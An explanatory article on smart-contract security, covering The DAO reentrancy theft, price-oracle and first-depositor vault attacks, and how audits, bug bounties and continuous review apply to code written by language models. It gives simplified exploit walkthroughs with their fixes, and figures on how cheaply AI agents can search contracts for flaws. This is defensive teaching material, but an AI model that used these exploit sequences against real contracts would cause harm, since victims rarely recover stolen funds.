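# Do smart-contract audits and bug bounties work for finding flaws in AI-written financial code?

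## Smart contracts, The DAO and the checks that followed

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in sync so that no single bank or company decides who owns what. Once deployed, the program holds and moves assets by its own rules. After some early and expensive failures, developers began hiring reviewers to read the code before launch, and often offering rewards to anyone who reports a flaw afterwards. Large language models now write much of the code that moves money, on blockchains and elsewhere. People who know both fields disagree about whether checks developed for human-written code also work on code written by these models.

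### How a contract holds money

Much of this history took place on Ethereum, a blockchain that launched in 2015 and whose currency is ether (ETH). A contract on Ethereum has an address and a balance, as a person's account does, but it also has code. Any person or contract can call its public functions. The caller pays a fee, known as gas, for each step of computation. Most programmers write contracts in a language called Solidity.

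The code is public because every computer on the network runs it to check the result and so needs a copy. Authors often publish the readable source as well, and *Security Considerations*, part of Solidity's official documentation, warns that even variables marked "private" are visible to everybody. There is also a commercial reason to make the code public. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, argued in 2016 that a contract's guarantees should hold even if its makers are dishonest, and outsiders can judge whether they do only if they can read the code.

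The code at a contract's address normally can't be changed. This reassures users, because nobody can quietly rewrite the terms, but it also preserves mistakes. *Smart contract security*, the Ethereum project's guide for developers, describes two workarounds. In the "proxy" design, one contract keeps the balances and forwards every call to a second contract that contains the logic, so the owners can upgrade by pointing the first contract at a replacement for the second. The cruder method is an emergency stop, a switch that blocks the vulnerable functions. Both require users to trust whoever controls them, and an upgrade that needs several parties' approval may come too late.

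A flaw in a smart contract can let an attacker take money directly, which most software flaws do not. Someone who breaks into a shop's website gets data and still has to find a buyer or a way to use it, whereas a contract holds the asset itself. If a sequence of calls makes the contract pay the wrong person, anyone who works out that sequence can send it, and the network will process the payment like any other. Programmers call such a sequence an exploit. The victims can seldom get the money back.

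### The DAO

The first large demonstration came in 2016 with The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation), an investment fund without managers. Slock.it, a start-up that wanted to connect door locks to the blockchain, wrote its code. Jentzsch (2016) recalled in *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* that the team began with a simple crowdfunding contract for its own product. It then gave token buyers a vote on how to spend the money, later gave them control of the money, and finally made the fund independent of Slock.it. Several people deployed copies of the finished code, and the community picked one at random. In four weeks that copy took in about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, which was about ten times what Slock.it had expected.

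Token holders voted on investment proposals, and volunteers called curators vetted them. To leave, a holder had to "split" by moving their share into a new child DAO that ran the same code. They then had to wait 27 days before starting the further steps that turned the share back into ordinary ether.

Slock.it had published The DAO's code so that anyone could audit it. According to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), the company also had the code reviewed by the designer of Solidity, the language it was written in.

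The first prominent public warning concerned the voting rules. On 26 May Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016), in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"*, pointed out that the fund controlled 16% of all ether and that its rules rewarded members for voting against their real opinions. The shorter version on Sirer's blog, Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), lists seven concerns. One is that anyone who voted could not split until the vote closed, so a member who thought a proposal was bad did better to leave at once, or to wait, than to vote No. This made it easier for a group to ambush the other members by voting Yes at the last minute on a proposal to pay itself the fund's money. A proposal with a 20% quorum could pass with a little over 10% of the votes, and one investor already held 7.7%, so that investor needed allies with only about 2.3% more.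 Mark, Zamfir and Sirer asked the curators to halt proposals, and suggested a grace period after each vote and a way to withdraw directly. Within a week The DAO's members had a motion of their own, which ChristophM (2016), in *Proposal #5*, described as a halt until a new contract fixed the worst problems with voting and splitting.

All seven concerns were about incentives. The flaw that drained the fund was a programming error of a kind specialists already knew. *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (Fortune, 2026), by someone who co-wrote the moratorium, traces the warnings about it to a colleague, Andrew Miller, in August 2014. The article doesn't separate the programming error from the incentive problems, but careful critics who examined The DAO in May found real defects and still missed the one exploited in June.

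### The reentrancy flaw

Reentrancy is a flaw that lets a called program call back into a contract before the contract has updated its records. It arises because sending ether to a contract on Ethereum can also run that contract's code. If contract A sends ether to contract B, B's code runs and A's function pauses partway through until B finishes. During that pause, B can call A again.

Here is simplified code for a vault with the flaw. In it, `msg.sender` is the caller, and `pay` stands for the command that sends the money and lets the recipient's code run.

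```
contract Vault {
    mapping(address => uint) record;     // what each depositor is owed

    function deposit() payable {
        record[msg.sender] += msg.value;
    }
    function withdraw() {
        uint owed = record[msg.sender];  // 1. read the record
        pay(msg.sender, owed);           // 2. send the money
        record[msg.sender] = 0;          // 3. update the record
    }
}
```

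Suppose the vault holds 100 units, 10 belonging to an attacker and 90 to other people. The attacker deposited the 10 through a contract programmed to call `withdraw` again whenever it receives money. The first call reads a record of 10 and pays out 10. That payment triggers the attacker's contract, which calls `withdraw` a second time. The first call has not reached step 3, so the record still shows 10.

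| Call to `withdraw` | Record at step 1 | Paid at step 2 | Left in the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2nd | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 3rd | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| … | 10 | 10 | … |
| 10th | 10 | 10 | 0 |

After the tenth payment, the attacker's contract stops calling. It has to stop before a payment fails, because in many designs a failed payment cancels the whole transaction, including the payments that worked. The ten unfinished calls then reach step 3 one after another, and each sets the record to zero, but the attacker has already taken out 100 after putting in 10.

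The cure is to swap two lines.

```
    function withdraw() {
        uint owed = record[msg.sender];  // 1. read the record
        record[msg.sender] = 0;          // 2. update the record
        pay(msg.sender, owed);           // 3. send the money
    }
```

The first call now reads 10, sets the record to 0 and pays 10. The attacker's contract still calls back, but the second call and any after it read 0 and pay 0. The other 90 units stay in the vault. Solidity programmers call this order "checks-effects-interactions" because the function checks that the request is allowed, updates its own records, and only then interacts with anyone else's code. A second defence is a lock, a flag that the function sets on entry and clears on exit. The function rejects any call that arrives while the flag is set.

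Reitwiessner (2016) explained nearly all of this in *Smart Contract Security*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog on 10 June, one week before the theft. The post's sample code cleared the record first. Reitwiessner worked on Solidity and knew The DAO's contract, since the same post explains a safeguard in that contract against a different problem, but he did not connect the reentrancy flaw with The DAO.

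CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) describes how news of the attack spread. A developer mentioned it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Peter Vessenes of the Blockchain Foundation blogged about it. Members of another project, Maker, tried it successfully on their own contract. A user called eththrowa then found the same mistake in the function that paid The DAO's members their rewards. Slock.it had a fix a day later. On 12 June its founder, Stephan Tual, wrote that this was "NOT an issue that is putting any DAO funds at risk today", as quoted in ITPro's *Hacker makes off with $60 million in cryptocurrency*.

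The fix behind that reassurance was only a proposed change, which The DAO's 23,000 voting members still had to adopt, so the flaw had been found but not removed. The fix was also incomplete. It reordered the steps inside the reward function, but the split function, which called the reward function, still moved a departing member's ether first and cleared the member's balance last. A reviewer who read the two functions separately could have approved the repaired reward function and missed the problem that arose when the split function called it.

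### The theft and the fork

On 17 June an attacker repeatedly called the split function from inside itself. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, announced the attack while it was still going on. The attacker took 3.6 million ether. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, valued the loss at the time at more than $60 million, about a third of the fund. White hats, researchers who find or use flaws to protect the owners, then ran the same exploit on what was left. Hacking Distributed (2016) reported that they moved the remaining funds, once worth around $100 million, to a safer child DAO.

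Some people doubted that "theft" was the right word. The same-day post in Hacking Distributed observed that The DAO had no written specification, and hardly any comments in the code, to show that its behaviour was wrong. The code was the only statement of the rules, and the attacker had followed it. This argument was partly rhetoric, but the difficulty is real, because a reviewer can report that a program departs from its purpose only if somebody has stated that purpose.

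The waiting period that had annoyed the critics in May now helped, because the stolen ether had to stay in a child DAO for about 27 days while the community argued about what to do. The first plan was a "soft fork", a change to the network's software that would make it reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. But the new software let people run code without paying for gas, so an attacker could clog the network for free, as Lange (2016) explained in *Security Alert* on 28 June.

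The remaining option was a "hard fork", which meant editing the ledger. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one", and let a poll of ether holders set the default in the Foundation's software. The fork took place on 20 July and was technically unusual. Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, records that it changed none of the protocol's rules and only moved the balances of a list of accounts into a new contract, from which members could reclaim 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens. The new contract collects the tokens before it sends the ether, because The DAO's split function had got that order wrong. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that about 12 million ether was moved and estimated that roughly 85% of miners (the operators who then added new blocks to the chain) had joined the fork.

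The rest objected, and some of them kept running the unedited ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. They argued in a published declaration that "code is law". In their view, people had bought into a platform that promised to run programs exactly as written, and its leaders had broken that promise for one group of investors after a rushed and unrepresentative poll. Fortune (2016) also reported charges of conflict of interest. Defenders of the fork could reply that the investors had never agreed to hand their money to a stranger, and that most of the network had accepted the change. People who held ether before the fork had coins on both chains afterward, as Buterin (2016) told them in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. The Foundation backed the edited chain.

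Developers who wrote contracts afterwards could not count on a similar rescue. The DAO's members got their ether back because the thief had to wait and the fund held a large share of all ether. When a mistake in Parity, a widely used wallet program, froze more than $300 million of ether in 2017, nobody edited the ledger and the money stayed frozen.

### The checks

Two days after the theft, Buterin (2016) published *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, which listed the failures so far and argued that every loss came from a gap between what a program did and what people had meant it to do. Because people cannot state their intentions completely, he said, no single tool would close the gap, and safety would have to come in layers. Much of what he asked for came about over the following years, though some of it was already under way. Merriam (2016), for example, had audited the token contracts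 of another project, Digix, that April.

The easiest protection is to write code in safer patterns. Checks-effects-interactions is the best-known example, and ConsenSys' *Designing Safer Smart Contracts* announced a public guide to such patterns that anyone could edit. Programmers can also take a standard token or a reentrancy lock from a shared library such as OpenZeppelin Contracts, which many people have already tested, instead of writing their own. Static analysers, which search code for known faulty patterns without running it, catch some of the remaining flaws. Formal verification takes more work because it requires a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification, and the proof does not cover errors or omissions in the specification.

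Outsiders then check the code through audits, audit contests and bug bounties. In an audit, hired experts review a fixed version of the code for a limited time and report their findings ranked by severity. In an audit contest, many researchers review the same code over a set period and share a prize pool according to the valid flaws they report. Code4rena and CodeHawks run such contests. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who privately reports a valid flaw in deployed code, usually with larger rewards for flaws that endanger more money. Through one such offer, a white hat reported a bug in Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, that would have let an attacker create unlimited ether.

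When all these checks fail, somebody usually publishes a post-mortem, an account of how the failure happened, what it cost and what changed. Jentzsch's history of The DAO is an early one, and sites such as Rekt now collect them.

Most of these practices use severity ratings so that the people fixing the code know what to fix first. Raters generally consider how much damage a flaw could do and how easily somebody could trigger it. Lange's warning about the soft fork already listed both at the top, as "Likelihood: High" and "Severity: High". The scales vary from firm to firm. Merriam sorted findings into medium, major and critical, while a later report on Digix, ChainSecurity's *Security Audit Report*, used high, medium and low and noted beside each finding whether the client had fixed it. "Serious bug" is a useful term for anything rated critical, high or medium, but one firm's count of serious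 bugs may not match another's.

Reentrancy attacks have continued despite all these measures. Reentrancy is still on the 2026 list of the top ten smart-contract risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026) gives the trading platform GMX, which lost $42 million in July 2025, as its recent example.

Other flaws can't be found by looking for a suspicious order of lines. Many contracts depend on a price oracle, a component that supplies the price of an asset. Suppose a lending contract lets people borrow half the value of their deposit and reads that value from a small exchange. A deposit of 1,000 tokens priced at 1 unit each should support a loan of 500. If an attacker first buys enough of the token to push its price to 4, the same deposit supports a loan of 2,000, and the attacker keeps the loan and abandons the deposit. The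 attacker can fund the purchases with a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. Every line of the lending contract may work as intended, but the contract relies on a price that an attacker can manipulate. The usual remedies are to combine several price sources or to average the price over time.

### Model-written code

Model-written code is code produced wholly or mostly by a large language model, whether or not a person then read it. How much a person reviews it varies. Some programmers accept a model's suggestions a line or a function at a time until the model has written most of the file, and have at least glanced at each piece. Others describe a feature, leave an agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) to write and test it, and read the changes before accepting them. In the least-reviewed case, someone asks for a whole program, sees that it runs,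 and uses it although nobody has read any of the code.

A `withdraw` function with two lines in the wrong order loses the same money wherever it falls on that range. But at the far end, there may be nobody who can explain why the function looks as it does, or who decided what it should do when a recipient calls back. How often a model makes such a mistake is a separate question from how often a human or model reviewer catches it. A model can get better at avoiding these mistakes without getting better at catching them, or the reverse.

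## Three answers to whether the practice carries over

In 2026 the lending platform Moonwell took on about $1.8 million of bad debt because of a price-oracle error in code that a model had helped to write. Several auditors and developers then publicly described how they would review such code. Some said they would change very little, because a reviewer can judge code without knowing who wrote it. Others would treat a model's code as untrusted until someone independent had checked it. A third group, including many of the firms that sell audits, is less concerned with who wrote the code and argues that a single review before launch no longer protects any code for long.

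### Judge the code as it stands

Pashov, who runs a firm that audits smart contracts, said the firm would not fundamentally change its process for model-written code. The blockchain runs a program the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The auditor has to check the order of payments and record-keeping, who may call which function, and where the prices come from, and these checks depend on what the program does with money.

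A different rule would also be hard to apply. People and models now write many programs together, and an outsider can't tell which lines came from which. A stricter process for model-written code would rely on developers to declare it, and those who had read their code least carefully would have the most reason not to. Auditors have also never had much reason to trust an author's credentials. For example, a review by the designer of Solidity did not catch the DAO's flaw.

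Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes a similar argument about testing from Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy. He says an automated integration test suite catches errors like Moonwell's, whether a person or a model makes them. A unit test checks one function by itself, while an integration test runs several parts of a system together, as they will run after launch, and checks the overall result. Here the useful test would have checked a token's price in the finished system and failed if it was absurd, but nobody had written one. Ohtamaa added that Claude, the Anthropic model that co-wrote the faulty change, can write such tests itself, so on his account models make the old remedy easier to apply.

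Hayden Adams, who founded the exchange Uniswap, addressed a different worry, that attackers with AI have made all blockchain finance unsafe. He said in CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?* that well-built contracts can still have strong security properties, and that AI will expose weak code, rushed launches and poor development practices sooner. If he is right, the care that went into a contract matters more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Adams and Pashov both have a stake in the answer, since Uniswap needs the public to trust contracts and Pashov sells the existing kind of audit.

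### Treat a model's code as untrusted

Fraser Edwards, who runs the digital-identity company cheqd, would treat model-written code as untrusted input. Programmers normally use that term for outside data, such as text typed into a web form, that a program must check before using. Edwards would also separate generation from validation, so that the person or model that writes the code does not also decide whether it is fit to use.

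*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) came to the same rule after examining contracts written by three models. It argues that models produce tidy code that compiles and resembles good open-source work, but lack a basic understanding of how attackers behave and how a blockchain executes a program. The dangerous result is a "logic vulnerability", such as an unsafe pricing formula, where the program runs exactly as written but what was written is wrong.

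Do and colleagues picture an inexperienced programmer who describes a contract in a chat window, confirms that the code's syntax is correct, and deploys it. They argue that asking the model to audit and repair its own work doesn't make this safe, because a model can miss flaws and declare faulty code sound. Attackers can download the public code and test it offline for as long as they like. The researchers conclude that a model's review of its own code cannot replace rigorous verification and independent auditing.

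*Who Owns the Test Oracle?* (Claude, 2026), a post published by the software consultancy Martinelli under the byline of Anthropic's model, explains why self-checking fails. (A test oracle is the source of a test's expected answer and is unrelated to price oracles.) When one agent writes a function and then a test for it, both rest on the same reading of the requirement. If that reading is wrong, the test is wrong in the same way, and the code passes. The post takes its example from Paul Stack's account of Swamp, a project where agents write every line. Swamp has more than 12,000 passing unit tests, and bugs still turn up at release.

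Suppose a client asks for a withdrawal fee of 30 basis points (0.3%) and the agent takes this to mean 3%. On a withdrawal of 1,000 units, the fee should be 3, but the agent's function charges 30. The agent's test also checks for 30, so it passes. Someone who wrote the test from the client's instructions, without seeing the function, would check for 3, and the test would fail.

Ohtamaa and people who treat the code as untrusted both want tests. Ohtamaa is content for the model to write them, but the others would want the expected answers to come from a source other than the model.

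The same worry applies when models do the auditing. SolanaFloor's *Vibe Coding Vulnerabilities* describes a worst case in which AI tools audit an economy of "vibe-coded" applications (built by prompting a model, often without understanding the result) with hardly any human oversight. According to the article, Mooly Sagiv, chief scientist at Certora, thought that AI audits could not reproduce the more interesting hacks, such as those on the financial platforms Euler V1 and Cork, and that it was unclear whether they beat static analysers even on simple hacks. Certora sells audits and formal verification, and Sagiv was describing the tools of the time, which newer ones may surpass. But the argument about shared misunderstandings would still hold, because even a very capable model that misread its instructions would write code and tests that agreed with each other.

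### Review continuously, with more of the work automated

OpenZeppelin, the firm behind the widely used contract library, says teams usually write the code, freeze it, send it for audit, wait weeks for the report, fix the findings, launch, and start again next quarter. Changes made between audits, including upgrades, new settings and new versions of third-party code, can go live unreviewed. OpenZeppelin maintains that the industry's most significant exploits came from code added or changed after the last review, rather than from flaws that auditors missed. It wants reviewers and software to examine every change as it is made.

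Some auditors think a review loses value even if the code stays the same. In *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, zkSecurity, a firm that specialises in advanced cryptography, calls a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases because knowledge about attacks has advanced so much. It expects live systems to need regular new audits.

The reason is the cost of attacking. A person who needs weeks to understand an unfamiliar program will only attack one that holds a lot of money. An agent can try many programs, and try each one repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of finding a given flaw, ten attempts would find it about 40% of the time and sixty would find it about 95% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to fail in similar ways, so the real figures would be lower, but an unreliable attacker can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. Xiao,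 Killian and colleagues, working on a project for Anthropic and the research programme MATS, put the average cost of having an agent search a contract at $1.22. They expect the time between a faulty contract's launch and its exploitation to keep shrinking, and urge defenders to adopt the same tools now.

Developers have sped up too. Sean Anderson, in *Collapsing the Security Review Cycle*, describes a client of the audit firm Sigma Prime that uses models to ship critical network code every two weeks. Sigma Prime would normally allow about four weeks to review that much code. After eight weeks, one team reviewing the batches in order would have received sixteen weeks of work and finished half of it. Jet Anderson (2026), at the insurer GEICO, makes the same complaint about ordinary corporate software in *The Agentic SDLC*. Security staff there approve code at fixed checkpoints, or "gates",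 and Jet Anderson argues that no process built on gates can keep up with the volume of code that agents produce. Jet Anderson proposes having agents check the code continuously instead.

Reviewing continuously and automating the review are separate proposals, and a firm can adopt one without much of the other. Sigma Prime has mostly changed when it reviews code. Its reviewers examine a baseline version in the usual way, then each change as developers submit it, and finally a single finished version, which the audit report covers. For the client that ships every two weeks, it also put its own engineers inside the development team. This takes extra reviewer time, because reviewers may check the same function at the start, after a change, and again before release. Models help with mapping the code and writing reports, but Sean Anderson says they still miss about 20% of critical bugs, and that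 the manual review needed to find those takes about 60% of an audit. If nobody can shorten that part, a four-week audit will still take about 2.4 weeks even if software does everything else instantly, which is longer than the client's release cycle.

The investment firm Paradigm puts more weight on automation. It built a test of security agents with OpenAI, and Yukseloglu (2026), in *EVMbench*, concluded from the models' rapid progress on it that agents will carry out "a growing portion of audits". Cantina, a marketplace for audits and bounties, now calls itself a continuous security platform and says that it is not a provider of point-in-time audits. At the audit firm Trail of Bits, agents have changed how reviews are prepared. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, recounts how the firm had agents spend six months building analysis tools and a formal model for Miden,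 an unusual system with almost no developer tools of its own. That work was continuous and automated, but its purpose was to prepare for an audit.

A few specialists think an audit should assess how a team develops its code rather than hunt for bugs. Sui's *AI Is Reshaping the Smart Contract Security Arms Race* reports on a panel of four security firms hosted by the blockchain's developers. Ben Samuels of Trail of Bits said an audit should make sure the development process produces code that can withstand whatever the next model can find, rather than try to outdo that model. Seth Hallem, Certora's chief executive, pointed out that a financial audit examines process as well as numbers. If they are right, it matters after all whether an AI wrote the code, because an auditor examining the process has to ask what the model did and who read the result.

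Nearly everyone who argues for continuous review also sells it. OpenZeppelin offers a subscription that includes its own AI Auditor, zkSecurity sells an auditing agent called zkao, and Cantina has a code-analysis product called Apex. Paradigm invests in crypto companies and offers its own auditing agent, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models that do the reviewing. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* notes that companies behind coding agents now sell tools for finding flaws that those agents may have written. These firms see a lot of code and may well be right about where it fails. But a subscription brings in steadier money than an occasional audit, and a vendor's figures for its own tool are weak evidence until someone else reproduces them.

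### What all three accept

None of these people proposes letting unreviewed code control money, and very few would do away with human auditors. OpenZeppelin calls point-in-time audits "essential" in its announcement of the product meant to fill the gaps between them. Jack Sanford, chief executive of the contest and bounty platform Sherlock, calls them "indispensable" in a press release on TechBullion, but adds that they were never meant to be sufficient on their own. zkSecurity says manual audits remain the main independent defence of most projects. Few people openly defend the strongest version of the continuous view, in which automated review replaces people, even among those who would profit from it, and the current disagreement is about how much of the work people should keep.

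There is wide agreement that no single check finds everything. All four experts on Sui's panel doubted that AI would find all bugs within a year. Hallem expected kinds of attack that nobody has yet imagined, and Samuels pointed out that a model can only find flaws in the code it examines. Hallem also described a job on which a Certora researcher and a model each found seven critical flaws, but only three were the same. Either alone would have missed four of the eleven. This is one anecdote from a company with something to sell, but it explains why auditors use models even when they doubt that models can replace them.

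Code review also doesn't address many security failures. According to Sherlock's *Web3 Security in 2026*, thieves took roughly $3.4 billion from blockchain projects in 2025, including about $1.5 billion in a single breach of the exchange Bybit. Many of the failures involved privileged access, the systems that sign transactions, or outside suppliers, and even a perfect contract audit would not stop a thief who has stolen a key.

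Someone still has to specify what the program is meant to do, because the gap between code and intention that Buterin described in 2016 remains. Models have made tests easy to write, as zkSecurity observes, but choosing which properties to test is still the hard part.

### Where they part

Seven disagreements remain, and evidence could settle or at least narrow each of them.

1. What do audits of human-written contracts achieve? Keeping the existing process is only good advice if the process works. The figures to look for are auditors' recall on serious bugs and the share of losses that came from code they had reviewed. OpenZeppelin's claim about changes made after the last audit is also open to checking, by comparing the version that an attacker exploited with the version that the auditors read.

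2. Do models make different kinds of mistake from people? A higher number of familiar mistakes would mean more work for the same reviewers and tools. Unfamiliar mistakes, or familiar ones in places where reviewers don't look, would support special handling. A fair comparison needs people and models to write programs for the same purpose and of similar size.

3. Does it matter to the reviewer that a model was the author? Researchers could give the same faulty code to the model that wrote it, to a different model and to a person, and compare their recall. If the first does much worse than the second, Edwards is right to separate generation from validation. A human programmer who misreads the instructions will also write a matching test, so the comparison should include people checking their own work.

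4. Can reviewers keep up? This depends on how much faster models make developers, how much faster they make auditors, and whether the extra code holds enough money to be worth reviewing. Sean Anderson's client is a single case, and an unusually demanding one.

5. Do bug bounties still pay for themselves when anyone can generate a report in minutes? Some programmes have closed because of the noise, and zkSecurity warns that closing also shuts out reports of real flaws that every earlier check missed. The share of reports that are valid, and the cost of sorting them, would show whether faster sorting is enough.

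6. Who learns from a published failure? A developer who reads a post-mortem may avoid that mistake for the rest of a career. A model may need the account in its training data or its instructions. zkSecurity suggests that after each bug a team should update its automated checks so that they can find the whole class again. The test is whether a flaw becomes rarer in new code once an account of it is public.

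7. How much of this depends on the blockchain? A bank's code, unlike a contract's, is private, and its staff can often stop or undo a transfer. Xiao and colleagues expect agents to reach private software too as they get better at reverse engineering, and Jet Anderson says that GEICO's kind of software already has the volume problem. Neither claim shows that public contests or large bounties would work for code that outsiders can't read.

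## What audits of human-written contracts catch and miss

Auditors who would review model-written code in the usual way assume that this method works on human-written code. Outsiders can check part of that assumption because many audit reports and most large thefts are public. An audit combines several kinds of work that find different kinds of flaw, so the figures are easier to interpret with the procedure in mind.

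### An audit step by step

Suppose a team has written a vault that pools and invests its users' money. The first depositor gets one share per unit. After that, the vault multiplies each deposit by the number of existing shares, divides by the money it already holds, and rounds down to a whole share. An attacker deposits 1 unit, gets 1 share, and then sends the vault another 9,999 units as a plain transfer, which earns no shares. The vault now holds 10,000 units against one share. When somebody else deposits 15,000 units, the vault calculates 1.5 shares and rounds down to 1. It now holds 25,000 units against two shares, so each share is worth 12,500. The attacker has gained 2,500 units at the other depositor's expense.

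Before an audit starts, the auditors and the client agree on what it covers. The developers stop changing the code, and the auditors record the exact version, usually by its commit hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. They also list which contracts they will read and which they won't. Anybody can later compare the code on the blockchain with the code the auditors saw. But the auditors normally don't check the website people use to reach the contracts, how the staff store their keys, or next month's version of the code.

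The auditors then work out what the code is supposed to do. They read the documentation, question the developers, and write down invariants, which are rules that should always hold. One invariant for the vault might be that a person who deposits money and immediately withdraws it gets the same amount back, give or take a unit. Auditors sometimes notice that the code breaks a rule just by writing the rule down. But if the developers have misunderstood their own product and the auditors accept their account of it, the auditors will check the code against the wrong standard in every later step.

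Static analysis is the cheapest step. A tool such as Trail of Bits' Slither would quickly flag The DAO's reentrancy flaw. The share vault's flaw is much harder for it to detect because the order of the lines is fine. It might warn about the division, but it would probably give the same warning about many harmless divisions.

Manual reading takes much longer. Auditors go through the functions that outsiders can call and ask what would happen if someone used strange amounts, called them in an unexpected order, or lacked permission. Sigma Prime's *DeFi Smart Contract Audit* lists first-depositor attacks among the things to examine, along with stale oracle prices, loans that the system fails to close in time, and changes made by other projects that the contract depends on. (DeFi, short for decentralised finance, covers lending, trading and investment services that run on smart contracts. Researchers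 call each service a protocol.) Experience helps a great deal, because an auditor who knows the first-depositor attack will be suspicious of any division by a balance that strangers can inflate. Auditors are worse at finding flaws that need several functions to combine, and they run out of time.

For those combinations, auditors can use a fuzzer, a program that calls the contract's functions many thousands of times with random amounts in random order. After each call, it checks whether an invariant has failed. A fuzzer has a good chance of finding the attack if it is given the deposit-and-withdraw rule and can make plain transfers. If nobody wrote that rule, the fuzzer could run for a week without reporting the attack.

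Some clients also pay for formal verification, which checks a rule against every possible sequence of calls, including those a fuzzer never tried. But it won't catch the attack if the rule is that the vault always holds enough money to pay out every share at its current value, because that rule holds throughout the attack.

The auditors then rate the flaws they have found, though these ratings are only forecasts of what attackers will manage to do. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) analysed audits in which Trail of Bits rated flaws by severity and difficulty. Severity is high if a flaw affects many users or has serious legal or financial consequences. Difficulty is low if an attacker could easily automate the exploit, and high if the attacker would need inside access or a second flaw. The share vault's flaw would probably be high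 in severity and low in difficulty, which is the worst combination.

Finally, the developers make changes, and the auditors test the code again before they publish their report. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, note that this can take several rounds. They add that the trade has no licensing requirement or generally accepted standard, so the process differs between firms.

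A fix can fail, as The DAO's did. The most direct test is to rerun the exploit on the repaired code. Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus (2025) did this in *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?*, using 91 hand-written exploits to test patches from seven automatic repair tools. The worst tool's patches stopped 29% of the attacks, and the best tool's 74%. Human developers may well do better, but an auditor who only checks that someone has edited the faulty line can't tell whether the fix works.

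### What tools could find in 2019

Groce and colleagues, most of whom worked at Trail of Bits, reviewed 246 findings from 23 of the firm's audits. The audits took a median of four person-weeks and produced a median of 10 findings. For each finding, they asked whether a tool could plausibly have caught it, making generous assumptions about the tool and its user. They paid special attention to the 27 findings with high severity and low difficulty.

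| Method | All 246 findings | The 27 most dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 65 (26%) | 9 (33%) |
| Testing against invariants | 91 (37%) | 17 (63%) |
| Either of the two | 126 (51%) | 21 (78%) |
| Neither | 120 (49%) | 6 (22%) |

In practice, though, auditors credited only four findings to a tool in their reports, and as far as the researchers could tell, people found all 27 of the most dangerous flaws by reading. Tools have improved since, and language models can now do some of the reading. But the table still shows why auditors value invariants so highly, since a person who writes good ones can leave much of the search for the worst flaws to a machine.

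The developers' own unit tests made no visible difference to the number of audit findings. Contracts with extensive tests had about 11 findings each, much the same as contracts with weak tests, and the two projects with no tests had nine and four. This evidence is weak, because there were only 23 audits and the projects without tests may have been simpler, but it counts against relying on the tests that come with the code. It applies less to Mikko Ohtamaa's proposal for catching errors like Moonwell's, which concerns integration tests of the finished system.

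Two other studies compared tools' results with actual attacks. *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (Perez and Livshits, 2021) searched the blockchain for attacks on 23,327 contracts that six analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable, and found signs of exploitation in fewer than 2%. Some warnings were false, and many of the contracts held too little money to be worth attacking. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos and colleagues, 2024) examined 127 damaging attacks and found that five popular tools would have prevented about 8% of them, all reentrancy attacks. The tools' warnings were therefore a poor guide to which contracts would lose money, and most losses came from flaws that the tools didn't look for.

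### Audit findings beside losses

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) is the largest comparison of what auditors report with what thieves do. Beyer works at Oak Security, a firm that sells audits. The study covers January 2022 to late March 2026 and compares 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 firms with 218 incidents listed by the news site Rekt. Those incidents cost about $7.76 billion in total.

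Auditors rated 17.2% of the findings critical or high and 22.4% medium, so about four in ten were serious bugs by this report's definition. Beyer sorted the findings and the losses by cause. A dash in the table means the study gives no separate figure.

| Cause | Share of audit findings | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Code quality | 13.0% | – |
| Missing checks on inputs | 10.0% | – |
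| Access control (who may call what) | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Price-oracle manipulation | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Reentrancy | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Stolen private keys | negligible | 24.4% |
| Phishing and similar deception | negligible | 19.5% |

Beyer uses the term "human-vector attacks" for stolen keys, phishing, tampering with suppliers' software and the capture of votes. These attacks account for 69 of the 218 incidents and 49.6% of the money lost. In the biggest, in February 2025, thieves tricked the people who approved transactions for the exchange Bybit into authorising a disguised upgrade. An audit had covered the contract involved, but not the screen those people used to approve the upgrade.

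Beyer attributes the mismatch between audit findings and losses to scope, since auditors read code and much of the money is lost in other ways. This is surely right about phishing, but there is another explanation for the mismatch in faulty logic. When auditors find a flaw and the developers fix it before launch, it appears among the findings and never among the losses. If audits worked perfectly, no flaw would appear in both.

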